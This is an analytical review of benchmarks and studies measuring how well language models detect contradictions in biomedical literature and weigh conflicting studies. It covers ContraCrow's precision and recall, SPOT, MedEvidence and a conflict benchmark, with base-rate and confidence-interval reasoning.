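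BioDivergence also contains almost no strict contradictions. The old test set had seven direct contradictions among 2,500 pairs, and the new one has none. Like the pairs used to test DrugCon, its pairs mainly test whether a model can recognise an apparent conflict. Hossain and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have been too reluctant to use the label. Llama's 66 would fit that explanation, but Llama may instead have missed the context.

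Human labels can be doubtful too. *Additional file 1*, a supplement to a preprint, covers 23 medical answers that the reference standard labels as contradicted by a passage of evidence. A human reviewer who knew the labels and could look things up agreed with only 13 of them. In an earlier blind check of a smaller sample, the same reviewer had found none of the seven labelled contradictions.

### Newer models

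The same 23 cases provide one of the few such tests of recent large models. GLM-5.1 identified five of the contradictions, a recall of 22%, and GPT-5.5 identified four, or 17%. Both were given a simple prompt that did not indicate which cases were contradictions. Two small language-inference models found two each. With a more structured prompt, GLM-5.1 found three instead of five. With so few cases, these differences could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's recall runs from 7% to 37%.

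Some of the misses were due to incomplete text. A companion document, *Supplementary Material S5*, shows that in at least seven cases the text given to the models was cut off before the contradiction appeared. A fairer test uses only the nine cases in its case-by-case table where the evidence was complete and the human reviewer also saw a contradiction. GPT-5.5 found three of them.

Of the 19 contradictions GPT-5.5 missed, it labeled the evidence insufficient in 14 and supportive of the answer in five. *Supplementary Material S5* attributes many of these errors to cautious wording in the evidence, which the models misread as reaching no conclusion. A reader who sees "insufficient evidence" may keep looking for support without learning that a study already contradicts the answer.

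In one case, however, the reference standard counted a non-significant result as contradicting a positive answer, while the model classified the result as insufficient evidence. The model may have been right, depending on the confidence interval.

*When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (September 2026) tests GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on an artificial problem with a known solution. Laboratories have repeated one another's experiments, but a copying accident may have reversed every result in some laboratories' records, turning increases into decreases. If laboratories A and B report the same direction for a shared experiment, either both sets of records are reversed or neither is. If B and C also agree on an experiment, but A and C disagree on a third, at least one of these three relations must be wrong. The model has to decide which laboratories' records were reversed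 so that its answer fits as many of the relations as possible.

The full problem has 12 laboratories and 24 constraints. The best solution satisfies 23 of them, the second best satisfies 22, and no other satisfies more than 21. The researchers gave each model 48 such problems, without tools or web access, and presented each problem in five ways. The table shows how often the models found the best solution.

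| Presentation | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical constraints | 90% | 96% |
| Scientific prose, with expected biology favouring the runner-up | 65% | 27% |
| Scientific prose, with expected biology favouring neither | 77% | 79% |
| Prose favouring the runner-up, plus a request to formalise the problem | 88% | 44% |
| The same, plus a statement that two laboratories ran each experiment | 85% | 92% |

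Both models could do the logic. Claude struggled when it had to extract the constraints from prose in which the runner-up solution matched what a biologist would expect. It chose the runner-up in 34 of the 48 problems written this way, but in only one when the prose favoured neither solution. GPT-5.6 Sol's score dropped less, and the drop could have been due to chance. Adding one sentence about the study design raised Claude's score from 44% to 92%, although the sentence did not reveal which reports belonged together. This suggests that a prompt for comparing real studies should state how the studies are related.

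Claude's preference for the expected biology may have been reasonable. The runner-up violated only one more constraint than the best solution, yet it agreed with expected biology in 15 to 21 more of the 44 reports. A scientist who saw so many results contradicting established biology might reasonably suspect that some had been recorded in reverse. The researchers do not treat the solution that satisfies more constraints as more scientifically correct. The same preference is more dangerous in a real literature, where it could lead a model to explain away a surprising but true finding. The experiment can't show how often this would happen, because the reports were synthetic and a language model had proposed which results counted as expected.

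### From pairs to papers

A good pairwise score helps in choosing a model for the judging step, provided the test had reliable labels and no overlap with the training data. It should best predict performance on claims that resemble the test pairs in subject, wording and amount of context. It does not show whether the model would notice a contradiction if the two claims were not placed side by side, or whether it can weigh several abstracts together, a separate skill that Zhang and colleagues test.

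*Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* provides some evidence on how well models notice contradictions within full papers. A human evaluator had found 13 in the papers that the models read, none of which did much to undermine a paper's reliability. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified any of these, and they caught just one of the 13. GPT-5 also found five that the evaluator had missed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found three, while some models reported contradictions that were not there. Since GPT-5 and the evaluator had only one contradiction in common, each probably missed many.

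## Across a whole literature, how many reported contradictions are real, and how many are missed?

A pairwise test gives the model two claims to compare, but a system that searches a real literature has to find the opposing studies itself. Experts can estimate its precision by checking a sample of the contradictions it reports. Recall is harder to measure because nobody knows in advance how many contradictions the literature contains, and there may be some that no one has noticed.

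*Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first large attempts to detect contradictions across a literature. FutureHouse's system ContraCrow searched for evidence against 3,180 claims from 93 biology papers. Experts checked 100 of the contradictions it reported and agreed with 70%.

### How ContraCrow works

ContraCrow searches with PaperQA2, an agent in which a language model selects which tool to use next. PaperQA2 writes a keyword query, collects candidate papers and splits them into passages. It ranks the passages by their embeddings, and a model summarises the closest matches and scores each for relevance. It can also follow citations to and from the relevant papers, or search again with different keywords. Once it has enough evidence, it writes an answer from the best summaries.

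Skarlinski and colleagues tested PaperQA2 on LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions about details that appear in the body of a recent paper but not in its abstract. When PaperQA2 gave an answer, it was right 85.2% of the time, compared with 73.8% for nine people with, or studying for, a doctorate in biology or a related science. These people had about a week and could use any online tool except AI. PaperQA2 declined to answer about a fifth of the questions, so over the whole set it did about as well as they did (66.0% and 67.7% correct, respectively).

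ContraCrow uses this agent to check a paper in four steps:

1. It splits the paper into passages of up to 5,000 characters, and GPT-4 Turbo lists the claims in each.
2. GPT-4 Turbo rates every claim out of 10 for quality and for how widely it applies. Claims that score below 8 drop out.
3. PaperQA2, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searches the literature for evidence against each remaining claim.
4. Claude places the claim on an 11-point scale from 0 (explicit agreement with the literature) to 10 (explicit contradiction). The midpoint, 5, means a lack of evidence, and ContraCrow reports a contradiction at 8 or above.

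### A test with known answers

To test the last two steps, Skarlinski and colleagues created ContraDetect, a set of statements made from LitQA2 questions. Half the statements contained the right answer, and half contained a wrong one that the question's source paper contradicted. In their example, "What color is grass?" becomes either "grass is green" or "grass is purple".

ContraCrow's scores separated false statements from true ones fairly well. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.842, so a randomly chosen false statement had about an 84% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen true one, compared with 50% for guessing. With the threshold at 8, ContraCrow had 73% accuracy and 88% precision, and it wrongly reported a contradiction for 7% of the true statements.

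These figures imply a recall of about 51%. Half the statements were false, so precision equals recall / (recall + 0.07), which is 0.88 when recall is 0.51. Recall calculated from the accuracy figure is 53%, and rounding can explain the difference. ContraCrow therefore missed about half of the false statements, even though each had a paper contradicting it.

Recall could be higher on real claims because LitQA2's questions concern obscure findings that ideally appear in only one paper, so a search that missed that paper would probably not find the contradiction elsewhere. It could be lower because a wrong multiple-choice answer directly contradicts the right one, while real findings often also differ in their conditions, which can make a contradiction harder to recognize.

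Skarlinski and colleagues also wrote 42 statements about things that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported on. ContraCrow labeled 98% of them "lack of evidence". This matters because many claims in real papers are probably new, and a system that treated missing evidence as disagreement would report many false contradictions.

### What the test implies for real papers

The 88% precision depends on half the statements being false. Contradicted claims are presumably much rarer in ordinary papers. The table shows what precision would be if recall stayed at 51% and the false-positive rate at 7%. These values are calculated from the published figures, not measured on real papers.

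| Contradicted claims, as a share of all claims | Claims the system would report as contradicted | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 88% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 45% |
| 5% | 9.2% | 28% |
| 1% | 7.4% | 7% |

At a base rate of 5%, nearly three in four reports would be false. But ContraCrow reported contradictions for only 6.85% of the 3,180 claims, which is lower than any figure in the middle column. At the test rates, it would have falsely reported contradictions for 7% of claims even if no claim in the 93 papers were contradicted. So the test rates cannot have held on real papers.

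One reason may be that the 7% false-alarm rate is imprecise. ContraDetect had at most 124 true statements, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 13%. Real papers probably also produce fewer false alarms, because ContraCrow rarely reports a contradiction when the literature doesn't cover a claim. If the experts were right to accept 70% of its reports, it falsely flagged only about 2% of the uncontradicted claims, less than a third of the rate in the test.

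The base-rate calculation is thus a good reason to distrust the 88%, but finding the true precision requires experts to examine the contradictions the system reports.

### Contradictions from 93 biology papers

The 6.85% amounts to about 218 claims, or 2.34 per paper. At PaperQA2's cost of $1 to $3 per query, checking one paper with 35 claims would have cost roughly $35 to $105.

One of the reported contradictions concerns LEF1, a protein that helps switch genes on. In a 2010 study of colorectal cancer, patients whose tumours contained LEF1 tended to live longer. A 2011 study linked high levels of LEF1 to shorter survival and to cancer that had spread to the liver. Both teams used tissue microarrays, in which a single slide holds small samples from many tumours, so the laboratory method doesn't obviously explain the difference. Differences between the patients might, since both results are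 correlations in particular groups of people. Skarlinski and colleagues call this an explicit contradiction, but before agreeing, a reviewer would want to compare the stage and treatment of the cancers.

Another kind of conflict arises when later research supersedes an older claim. According to a claim from 1985, GBP, a protein that cells make in response to interferon, is found only in the cytosol, the fluid inside the cell. ContraCrow cited more recent research that found it in several other compartments and membranes. The contradiction is real, but few specialists would still be arguing about it.

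The third example is weaker. ContraCrow flagged a study as contradicting the claim that a variant of the gene ZNF804A has a positive effect on brain structure in people with schizophrenia. Skarlinski and colleagues describe the opposing study as the later one, but in their reference list it is from 2015 and the source of the claim is from 2019. That source is also a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies. A single study can easily differ from the average of many, and this one may be included in that average.

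### What the experts saw

The 70% figure comes from five experts, who each judged 20 of the 100 claims. Only one expert judged each claim. The 95% confidence interval is 60% to 78%.

The experts received ContraCrow's reasoning and the passages it had cited, with instructions to consider only these. They could reject a bad argument, but they could not easily notice evidence that ContraCrow had left out. Reading an argument for a contradiction may also make people more likely to see one. Skarlinski and colleagues shared this concern and ran a second test without the reasoning.

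In that test, experts received 30 claims, each with up to 15 passages that PaperQA2 had judged relevant. ContraCrow had reported contradictions for 20 of the claims and none for the other 10. At least two experts judged each claim. On average, they agreed with ContraCrow on 60% of the claims and with one another on 75.5%. Random guessing would have matched ContraCrow on about 50%.

The 60% agreement covers all 30 claims, including ten for which ContraCrow reported no contradiction, so it is not a precision. It amounts to roughly 18 claims. If the experts agreed with ContraCrow on all ten claims without a reported contradiction, they confirmed only eight of the 20 reported contradictions, or 40%. If they disputed three of the ten, they confirmed 11, or 55%. Skarlinski and colleagues suspect that most of the disagreement came from ContraCrow's overconfidence, which would suggest a precision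 closer to 40%.

The blind test probably underestimates precision, while the first test probably overestimates it. PaperQA2's passages in this experiment were up to 7,000 characters long, so 15 of them together could be as long as a long research paper. An expert could easily miss a contradiction in that much text. One expert who had taken many of FutureHouse's other tests volunteered that this was the hardest. The true precision could be anywhere between about 40% and 70%, and a sample of 30 claims is too small to narrow that range.

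In the first test, keeping only ContraCrow's highest-scoring claims would not have made the list more reliable. Experts agreed with 70% of the claims that scored 8 and 70% of those that scored 9 or 10. With 50 claims in each group, though, chance could hide a difference of up to about 18 percentage points.

Skarlinski and colleagues also give an F1 of 0.82 for the first test, which corresponds to a precision of 70% and a recall of 100%. The experts saw only claims that ContraCrow had reported, so the test could not count any contradictions that ContraCrow missed. The F1 therefore adds no information beyond the 70% precision.

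The best system in the TREC trial described earlier had a much lower precision, 8.3%. One reason may be that it could return contradicting abstracts for every sentence, whereas ContraCrow reported nothing for 93% of its claims. A system's precision may depend as much on how readily it returns nothing as on how well it judges a pair.

### Is 1.64 per paper a minimum?

Multiplying the 2.34 contradictions that ContraCrow reported per paper by 70% gives 1.64. Skarlinski and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number per paper that experts could confirm in the biology literature, because ContraCrow must have missed some.

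The figure of 1.64 contradictions per paper isn't a guaranteed minimum, because ContraCrow's precision and recall aren't known for real papers. Missed contradictions would make it too low, but false reports that the experts accepted would make it too high. If precision was 70% and recall 51%, the papers contained about 3.2 contradictions each. If precision was only 40%, ContraCrow found 0.94 real contradictions per paper, and the total would be 1.8 with a recall of 51% but 1.2 with a recall of 80%.

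Sampling also adds uncertainty. The number of reports varied widely from paper to paper, and the experts checked fewer than half of them. Even if every expert verdict was correct, the 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 1.64 runs from roughly 1.3 to 2.0.

The number also depends on what is counted. The experts were told that claims from the same passage might be redundant, so a single disagreement could be counted more than once. They were also told to judge only whether the evidence conflicted with the claim, not the quality or truth of the evidence. The 1.64 therefore includes outdated claims, such as the one about GBP, and probably some conflicts that are only apparent. It is a reasonable estimate of how many conflicts per paper would look convincing to an expert who had read ContraCrow's argument.

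### Contradictions that models overlook

To measure how many contradictions a system misses, researchers need to know where some are. They can use errors that reviewers or a paper's own authors have pointed out, or plant errors themselves. Most of these tests cover contradictions within a single document and give the model all the relevant text. Because they don't test retrieval, recall across a literature could be even lower.

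For the 23 medical answers described in the previous section, *Contradiction recall ladder data* reports recall ranging from 4% for a DeepSeek model with a structured prompt to 22% for GLM-5.1. The human reviewer found none of the contradictions in a blind check, then 57% after seeing the labels, which suggests that much of the difference came from knowing what to look for.

Using a second model would have helped little here. In the nine fairest cases, DeepSeek, with the simple prompt, found the same three contradictions as GPT-5.5 and missed the same six, according to the table in *Contradiction Error Taxonomy and Truncation Confound Analysis*.

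#### One of 13 in full papers, 12 of 13 in excerpts

*Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* tested whether models miss contradictions because they cannot recognise them. It used 24 papers on whether a virus resembling one that causes breast tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. As the previous section reported, GPT-5 found only one of the 13 contradictions that a human evaluator had found in the full papers.

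The researchers then gave the models only the passages, figures or tables that contained these contradictions. GPT-5 now found 12 of the 13, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 11 and GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model, found nine. Both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found a contradiction that required them to interpret an image of an electrophoresis gel, which laboratories use to separate molecules by size.

The researchers blame the length of the full papers, which is probably part of the explanation, but the papers fit within the models' limits, so the models had all the text they needed. In the first run, the models also had to answer 77 questions about each paper, only a few of which concerned contradictions. A model asked only about contradictions might have found more. The excerpts also made the task easier because every one contained a contradiction, which a real search can't guarantee. A model inclined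 to report contradictions everywhere would have scored well.

In the full papers, false alarms were a problem mainly for the smallest model. GPT-5 reported eight contradictions, and six were real. GPT-5 Nano reported four, and none were real. It claimed, for example, that sample sizes were inconsistent when they weren't.

We can roughly estimate the total number of contradictions, including those that both GPT-5 and the human missed, from the overlap between their findings. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. The human found 13 contradictions and GPT-5 found six, with one in common. The standard formula for small samples gives an estimate of (14 × 7) / 2 − 1, or 48 contradictions in the 24 papers. On that estimate, the human found about 27% of them and GPT-5 about 13%.

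The human and the model found only one contradiction in common, so this estimate is very uncertain. The formula also assumes that the model is no less likely to find a contradiction if the human has found it. If the two tend to notice different kinds of error, the total is smaller than estimated, though it can't be below the 18 they found between them. Even if the total is only 18, the human evaluator missed more than a quarter of them, so a recall figure based on one person's list can be misleading.

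#### Mentioning a figure without checking it

In *When Figures Disagree with Text*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used 31 manuscripts in which peer reviewers had documented a conflict between the figures and the text. In one, the caption described a set-up as taking text inputs, but the diagram showed a photograph going into it. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reviewed the complete manuscripts with no hint that anything was wrong.

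Of the 1,445 reviews, 60.6% mentioned the flawed figure or table, but only 3.3% identified the conflict, according to the two models that graded them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 37 of the 47 successful reviews. It identified the conflict in 15.3% of its reviews, while the other five models together did so in less than 1%. These rates may be too high, because when two of the researchers checked 19 of the successful reviews, both confirmed only ten.

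In a separate run, the models identified the conflict in 4.3% of reviews without help and in 20.4% when the prompt named the flawed figure without stating that it was flawed. Telling the models to check for contradictions, without naming a figure, made no clear difference. Letting them choose which figures to check did not help either. They ranked figures by how central each was to the paper, and the flawed one was in their top three only 34% of the time.

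Both experiments suggest that much of the difficulty is in deciding what to compare. A fluent summary of a figure is no evidence that the model has checked it against the text. But deciding what to compare isn't the only difficulty, since the models still missed about four in five conflicts when they were told which figure to check.

### Errors in published papers, and planted ones

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents SPOT, a benchmark of 91 errors that researchers had acknowledged in 83 of their own published papers. Each error was serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. At that precision, a reader would have had to check about 16 of its reports to find one of the acknowledged errors.

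Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and SPOT covers more than contradictions. Faulty equations and proofs account for 37 of its errors and duplicated images for 27. Only 18 are mismatches between the values in a paper's text, tables and figures. The reported precision might also be slightly too low, because Son and colleagues counted every report that didn't match an acknowledged error as false, though they considered it very unlikely that many of these were real errors.

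Planted contradictions allow much larger tests. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) started with 257 AI conference papers. A model mapped how the statements in each paper supported its main claims. GPT-4.1 then produced 1,164 altered copies, each with one passage rewritten to contradict the original. This let the researchers compare errors in a main claim with errors in details several steps away from it.

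They tested their own reviewing system, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4 and reads a paper in three passes, writing first an outline, then detailed notes, and finally the review. They compared it with older systems, including LLM-Review, which runs on an OpenAI model. To separate the effect of the model from that of the design, they also ran LLM-Review on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the percentage of planted contradictions that each system found.

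| System | In a main claim | One step away | Two steps away | Three steps away | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-pass system, four reviews | 73% | 47% | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| Three-pass system, one review | 61% | 32% | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| LLM-Review with Claude | 35% | 23% | 8% | 8% | 16% |
| LLM-Review with an OpenAI model | 15% | 8% | 4% | 3% | 6% |

Both the model and the system's design had a large effect on the share of contradictions found. Replacing the model in LLM-Review raised it from 6% to 16%, and the three-pass system found 28% with the same model. Two other older systems also found about 6%, even though they combined several reviews. A low score from one system is therefore weak evidence of what its model could do with better instructions.

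The true detection rates are probably somewhat higher than the measured ones. OpenAI's o3 judged whether each review had identified the planted contradiction, and in a check it recognised only 86.8% of the three-pass system's correct identifications. Correcting for this would raise the overall rate from 41% to about 47%.

Some of the planted changes may also have been impossible to detect. In one example, GPT-4.1 changed several experimental settings, including a threshold from 0.2 to 0.5. If the paper gave the original value nowhere else, the new value didn't contradict anything. Such changes are more common far from the main claims, so part of the decline across the table may be due to the test rather than the models.

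Other features of the test make it easier than real reviewing. Human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 planted contradictions did not flow naturally from the surrounding text, which could make them easier to detect. The examples include blunt reversals, such as a paper that describes its own method as offering nothing new. The score also counts only detections, so false objections do not lower it.

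Teo and colleagues found lower rates for real mistakes. They ran the systems on 211 papers that their authors had withdrawn, mostly in mathematics and physics, and compared the reviews with the authors' explanations. The three-pass system raised a problem similar to the one the authors gave in 26.1% of the papers, and exactly the same one in 16.1%. On the looser standard, its success rate fell from 32% for papers of up to ten pages to 14% for those of 21 to 30 pages. Many of the errors were flawed proofs, which may be harder to recognise than contradictions, so these lower rates don't show how much easier planted contradictions are to detect than real ones.

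### Searching more than once

Running the search again finds more errors. With four reviews instead of one, the three-pass system's detection rate rose from 28% to 41%, and it was still rising at six. Son and colleagues found a larger gain with o3, which identified 18.4% of SPOT's errors in a single run but 37.8% in at least one of four runs. The models seldom found the same errors each time.

Each extra run also adds false alarms. At a precision of 6%, a run of o3 produced about 15 wrong reports for every right one, and four runs could produce up to four times as many wrong reports. Keeping only errors reported in several runs would shorten the list but discard many real errors, because the models found those inconsistently too.

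## Do models weigh conflicting studies as expert reviewers do?

A model given all the relevant studies can still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Two benchmarks test only this step, with researchers supplying the studies and comparing the model's conclusion with one that experts reached. The results seem to conflict. Models often gave a firm answer on the first benchmark where the experts were uncertain, but on the second they often gave no firm answer where the experts had chosen one.

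### Matching Cochrane's conclusions

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) describes the first benchmark, MedEvidence. Its 284 questions come from 100 Cochrane reviews published between 2014 and 2024. Each question asks how one treatment compares with another on a given outcome. The model reads the studies behind the review's finding, in full if they are openly licensed and otherwise as abstracts. It then picks one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. "Uncertain effect" means the reviewers analysed the data but could not reach a conclusion, while "insufficient data" means they had too little to analyse.

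In one question, three trials of resuscitation by untrained bystanders compared continuous chest compressions with compressions paused for rescue breaths. None of the trials found a significant difference in survival, so a model answered "no difference". The reviewers had pooled the trials and found better survival with continuous compressions (risk ratio 1.21, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46), so the correct answer was "higher". The model had treated non-significant results as evidence of no effect, the error that McKenzie and Brennan warn against.

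Polzak and colleagues tested 25 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025. DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% of its answers correct, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. Extra training on medical texts did not help, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were not consistently better than the others. Polzak and colleagues had reported the same best score in a first version from May 2025, which covered 24 models. They later added gpt-oss-120B and a comparison with doctors.

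Three doctors from outside the project each answered 20 of the questions, spending about ten minutes on each and reading the same texts as the models. They scored between 65% and 75%, averaging 72%. Twenty questions are too few to establish Polzak and colleagues' conclusion that models lag behind clinicians. The best doctor got 15 right, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 53% to 89%, and the best model's score lies inside it. For every one of the 20 questions, at least one doctor answered correctly, but there were 53 questions out of the 284 that every model got wrong, which is a better sign that the models were missing something.

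Scores depended heavily on whether the individual studies agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study, read alone, pointed to the review's conclusion, but only 41% of the time when none did. The true gap is probably smaller, because DeepSeek V3 also classified what each study pointed to. The same misreading could make a study count as disagreeing with the review and make the final answer wrong. For a question with only one study, agreement with the review and accuracy are almost the same measure. Two of the doctors repeated the classification for 50 questions each and agreed with the model 74% of the time.

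Conflict between studies is only part of the difficulty, since no model reached 60% on questions with a single study. One of these questions, which every model got wrong, concerns methylphenidate, a stimulant, as a treatment for fatigue in Parkinson's disease. In the trial, fatigue fell significantly in the drug group but not in the placebo group, and DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug reduces fatigue. This conclusion doesn't follow, because the placebo group also improved somewhat and the two improvements may not have differed by much. The reviewers compared the groups with each other and found no difference.

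### Where the reviewers were uncertain

Models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", an answer they rarely gave. For example, a trial in schools compared daily coronavirus testing with ten days of isolation for pupils and staff who had been near an infected person. The rate of confirmed symptomatic infections was 0.96 times as high with daily testing (interval 0.75 to 1.22). The correct answer was "uncertain effect", but DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", and every other model was wrong too.

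The reviewers had called the effect uncertain because the interval ranged from a quarter fewer infections to a fifth more, and because many schools were missing test results for staff, which could have biased the comparison. The model had the full text of the trial but mentioned neither problem. It also answered a slightly different question, since the reviewers wanted to know about all infections, including those without symptoms.

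Some of the models' errors on uncertain effects may come from the answer key. The annotators assigned "no difference" whenever a review reported "no significant difference", and "uncertain effect" when the reviewers wrote that they could not tell. Two reviews with the same data could have different correct answers, depending on how their authors phrased a non-significant result. The better models confused these two answers more often than any other pair.

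Polzak and colleagues tried to make the models more sceptical by using a longer prompt. They asked the models to summarise each study, note its design and population, grade it on a standard hierarchy of evidence, and then answer from their own summaries. This helped the five weakest models but lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy by nearly 20%. The models were still less accurate when the reviewers were less certain of the evidence.

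This result is weaker evidence than it seems that models can't grade studies. The evidence hierarchy ranks studies mainly by type, with randomised trials above observational studies. Most Cochrane reviews pool randomised trials, so the hierarchy would often place all the studies at nearly the same level. It would not have flagged the missing test results in the school trial. A model that answers from summaries may also lack the numbers it needs.

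Worked examples in the prompt helped some models more. With three examples, Llama 4 Maverick's score rose from 45% to 63%, slightly above DeepSeek V3's best score, although DeepSeek V3 did worse with examples. Much of Maverick's gain may come from better formatting, since without examples more than 40% of its answers were not in the required form and counted as wrong.

### Newer models

The newest model in MedEvidence dates from August 2025, and the closest tests of later models use different tasks. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, Wang and Chen (2025) found that GPT-5 was only 2% to 6% better than the much smaller GPT-4o-mini on questions drawn from systematic reviews. Both models were weaker at classifying the quality of the evidence. They were more accurate about widely cited reviews, so they probably relied partly on memory.

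*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested how well models could write the conclusion of a meta-analysis from the abstracts of its studies. Three models, one of which was also being tested, scored the conclusions from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, scoring 3.16 when it had exactly the right abstracts. But it scored 2.90 with only the meta-analysis's title when it first broke the question into smaller ones, so the abstracts added little to what it already knew or could guess. It had an advantage over the other models, because the researchers had used it to discard meta-analyses whose conclusions it could not infer from the abstracts.

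Ha and colleagues also reversed the findings in every abstract. Scores fell to about 1, and the researchers call the models' acceptance of false evidence a universal vulnerability. But a reviewer given a consistent set of abstracts would also report their findings. To reject the abstracts, a model would have to rely on its memory instead of the studies, which would be harmful whenever new research overturned an old belief.

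In other tests, the model has to find the evidence itself. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, had eight models and research agents answer Cochrane questions using the open web, with the Cochrane reviews blocked. They split each answer and each Cochrane conclusion into single facts and compared them. The best system, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, had an F1 of 0.337. That is a poor result, but it reflects failures of search as well as judgement, and omissions lower the score even if they might not change the main conclusion.

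*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested newer models using MedEvidence's five answer classes. In October 2026, four open-weight models searched for evidence on 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published since July. The models almost never got the direction of the effect wrong in the 639 answers where they had found and read the review behind the question. They got it wrong in 20% of the 114 answers where they never retrieved that review and relied on other sources. That looks better than MedEvidence's error rate of 38% or more, but the models could find older reviews of the same question, and a language model graded the answers. The study did not include the leading commercial models.

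### Choosing a side

The second benchmark, *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang et al., November 2026), supplies two to four abstracts per question. Zhang and colleagues searched a database of relationships extracted from medical papers for pairs, such as a drug and a gene, for which different abstracts reported opposite effects. A language model sorted these cases into the four evidence states from the first section, and two expert reviewers checked a sample of 5,000.

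A case stayed in the benchmark only if both reviewers accepted its evidence state and proposed answer and a final check by a language model found no fault. Of the 1,500 proposed cases of compatible evidence, 96% passed, compared with only 60% of the apparent conflicts and 52% of the substantive ones. The experts evidently also found it hard to recognise substantive conflicts or agree on their answers. The final set has 3,602 questions, including 780 substantive conflicts.

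Zhang and colleagues scored eight models on three separate tasks:

1. Recognition: the model names the evidence state.
2. Behaviour: the model answers the question in the way the evidence state requires, and backs its answer with the abstracts. For a substantive conflict it must choose one conclusion and give a reason.
3. Agreement: the model's main conclusion matches the reference answer.

In the recognition task, the models often rated conflicts as milder than they were. On average, they identified 51% of substantive conflicts and labelled another 35% as apparent, wrongly attributing the disagreement to differences between the studies. They also labelled 30% of apparent conflicts as compatible evidence. These averages include some small models. Across all four states, GPT-6.1 Terra was right 79% of the time and Gemini 3.6 Flash 78%, compared with 50% for the weakest model.

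The table shows how often each model's conclusion agreed with the reference answer. In these runs, the prompt gave the evidence state and explained how to handle it, so the models did not have to recognise it themselves. For a substantive conflict, the prompt instructed them to choose a side.

| Model | Compatible | Apparent conflict | Insufficient evidence | Substantive conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
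| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92% | 93% | 100% | 34% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 96% | 93% | 100% | 19% |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 95% | 93% | 100% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85% | 82% | 96% | 12% |
| MedGemma-27B | 86% | 81% | 53% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92% | 92% | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84% | 72% | 58% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 89% | 77% | 99% | 4% |

The high scores for apparent conflicts came from questions that Zhang and colleagues had rewritten to include the condition that resolves the conflict. One question was about the effect of a form of cholesterol on cells from the wall of the human aorta, and the opposing result came from a different kind of cell. The model only had to find the abstract about the right cells, not work out why the two results disagreed.

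On substantive conflicts, telling models to choose a side had little effect on agreement, which averaged 13% without the instruction and 14% with it. Models chose a side more often, but they also gave more reasons that the abstracts did not support and more often withdrew their conclusion a few lines later. An automated analysis of the 5,376 failures with the instruction found that the model gave no preferred conclusion in 69% of them, and that only about 1% came from misreading an abstract.

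The stronger models failed differently. Gemini 3.6 Flash declined to choose in 32% of its failures, and in 42% it chose a conclusion that one of the abstracts supported but the reviewers had not preferred. The figures for GPT-6.1 Terra were 40% and 29%.

All these scores depend somewhat on the grader. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the models under test, graded the answers. When Gemini 3.6 Flash regraded 144 answers on substantive conflicts, it accepted 24% as agreeing with the reference, compared with DeepSeek's 15%. With either grader, the models did far worse on substantive conflicts than on the other evidence states.

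Zhang and colleagues also limited reasoning in the two strongest models, turning it off for GPT-6.1 Terra and setting it to the minimum for Gemini 3.6 Flash. More reasoning might have helped these models weigh the studies, but it doesn't guarantee high agreement with the reference. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash used its default reasoning and agreed only 13% of the time. A fair test of reasoning's effect would run the same model with and without it.

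### One question in detail: ANP and renin

The conflict described in the first section, between rat experiments on how the heart hormone ANP affects the enzyme renin, is one of the 780. The model receives the question "What is the relationship between ANP and renin?" and four abstracts. Two of the abstracts report that ANP stimulates renin, but the reference answer, inhibition, comes from a third. The grading rules would treat four possible answers as follows.

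| Possible answer | Behaviour | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ANP inhibits renin, although some experiments on rat kidneys found the opposite | Pass, if the abstracts support the stated reason | Pass |
| ANP stimulates renin, although other experiments on rats found the opposite | Pass, if the abstracts support the stated reason | Fail |
| ANP can stimulate or inhibit renin, depending on the experiment | Fail | Fail |
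| The experiments conflict, and these abstracts do not settle the question | Fail | Fail |

The second answer is wrong by the reviewers' standard but can still pass the behaviour task. The fourth makes no false statement about ANP but fails both tasks. Under the grading instructions, a model that declines to choose fails "even if scientifically defensible".

Physiology textbooks, which describe ANP as an inhibitor of renin, support the reviewers here. A model may well have learned this in training, but it was instructed to use only the abstracts. An abstract seldom contains enough detail to judge whether an experiment was sound, so the model had little information beyond the type of experiment and the result.

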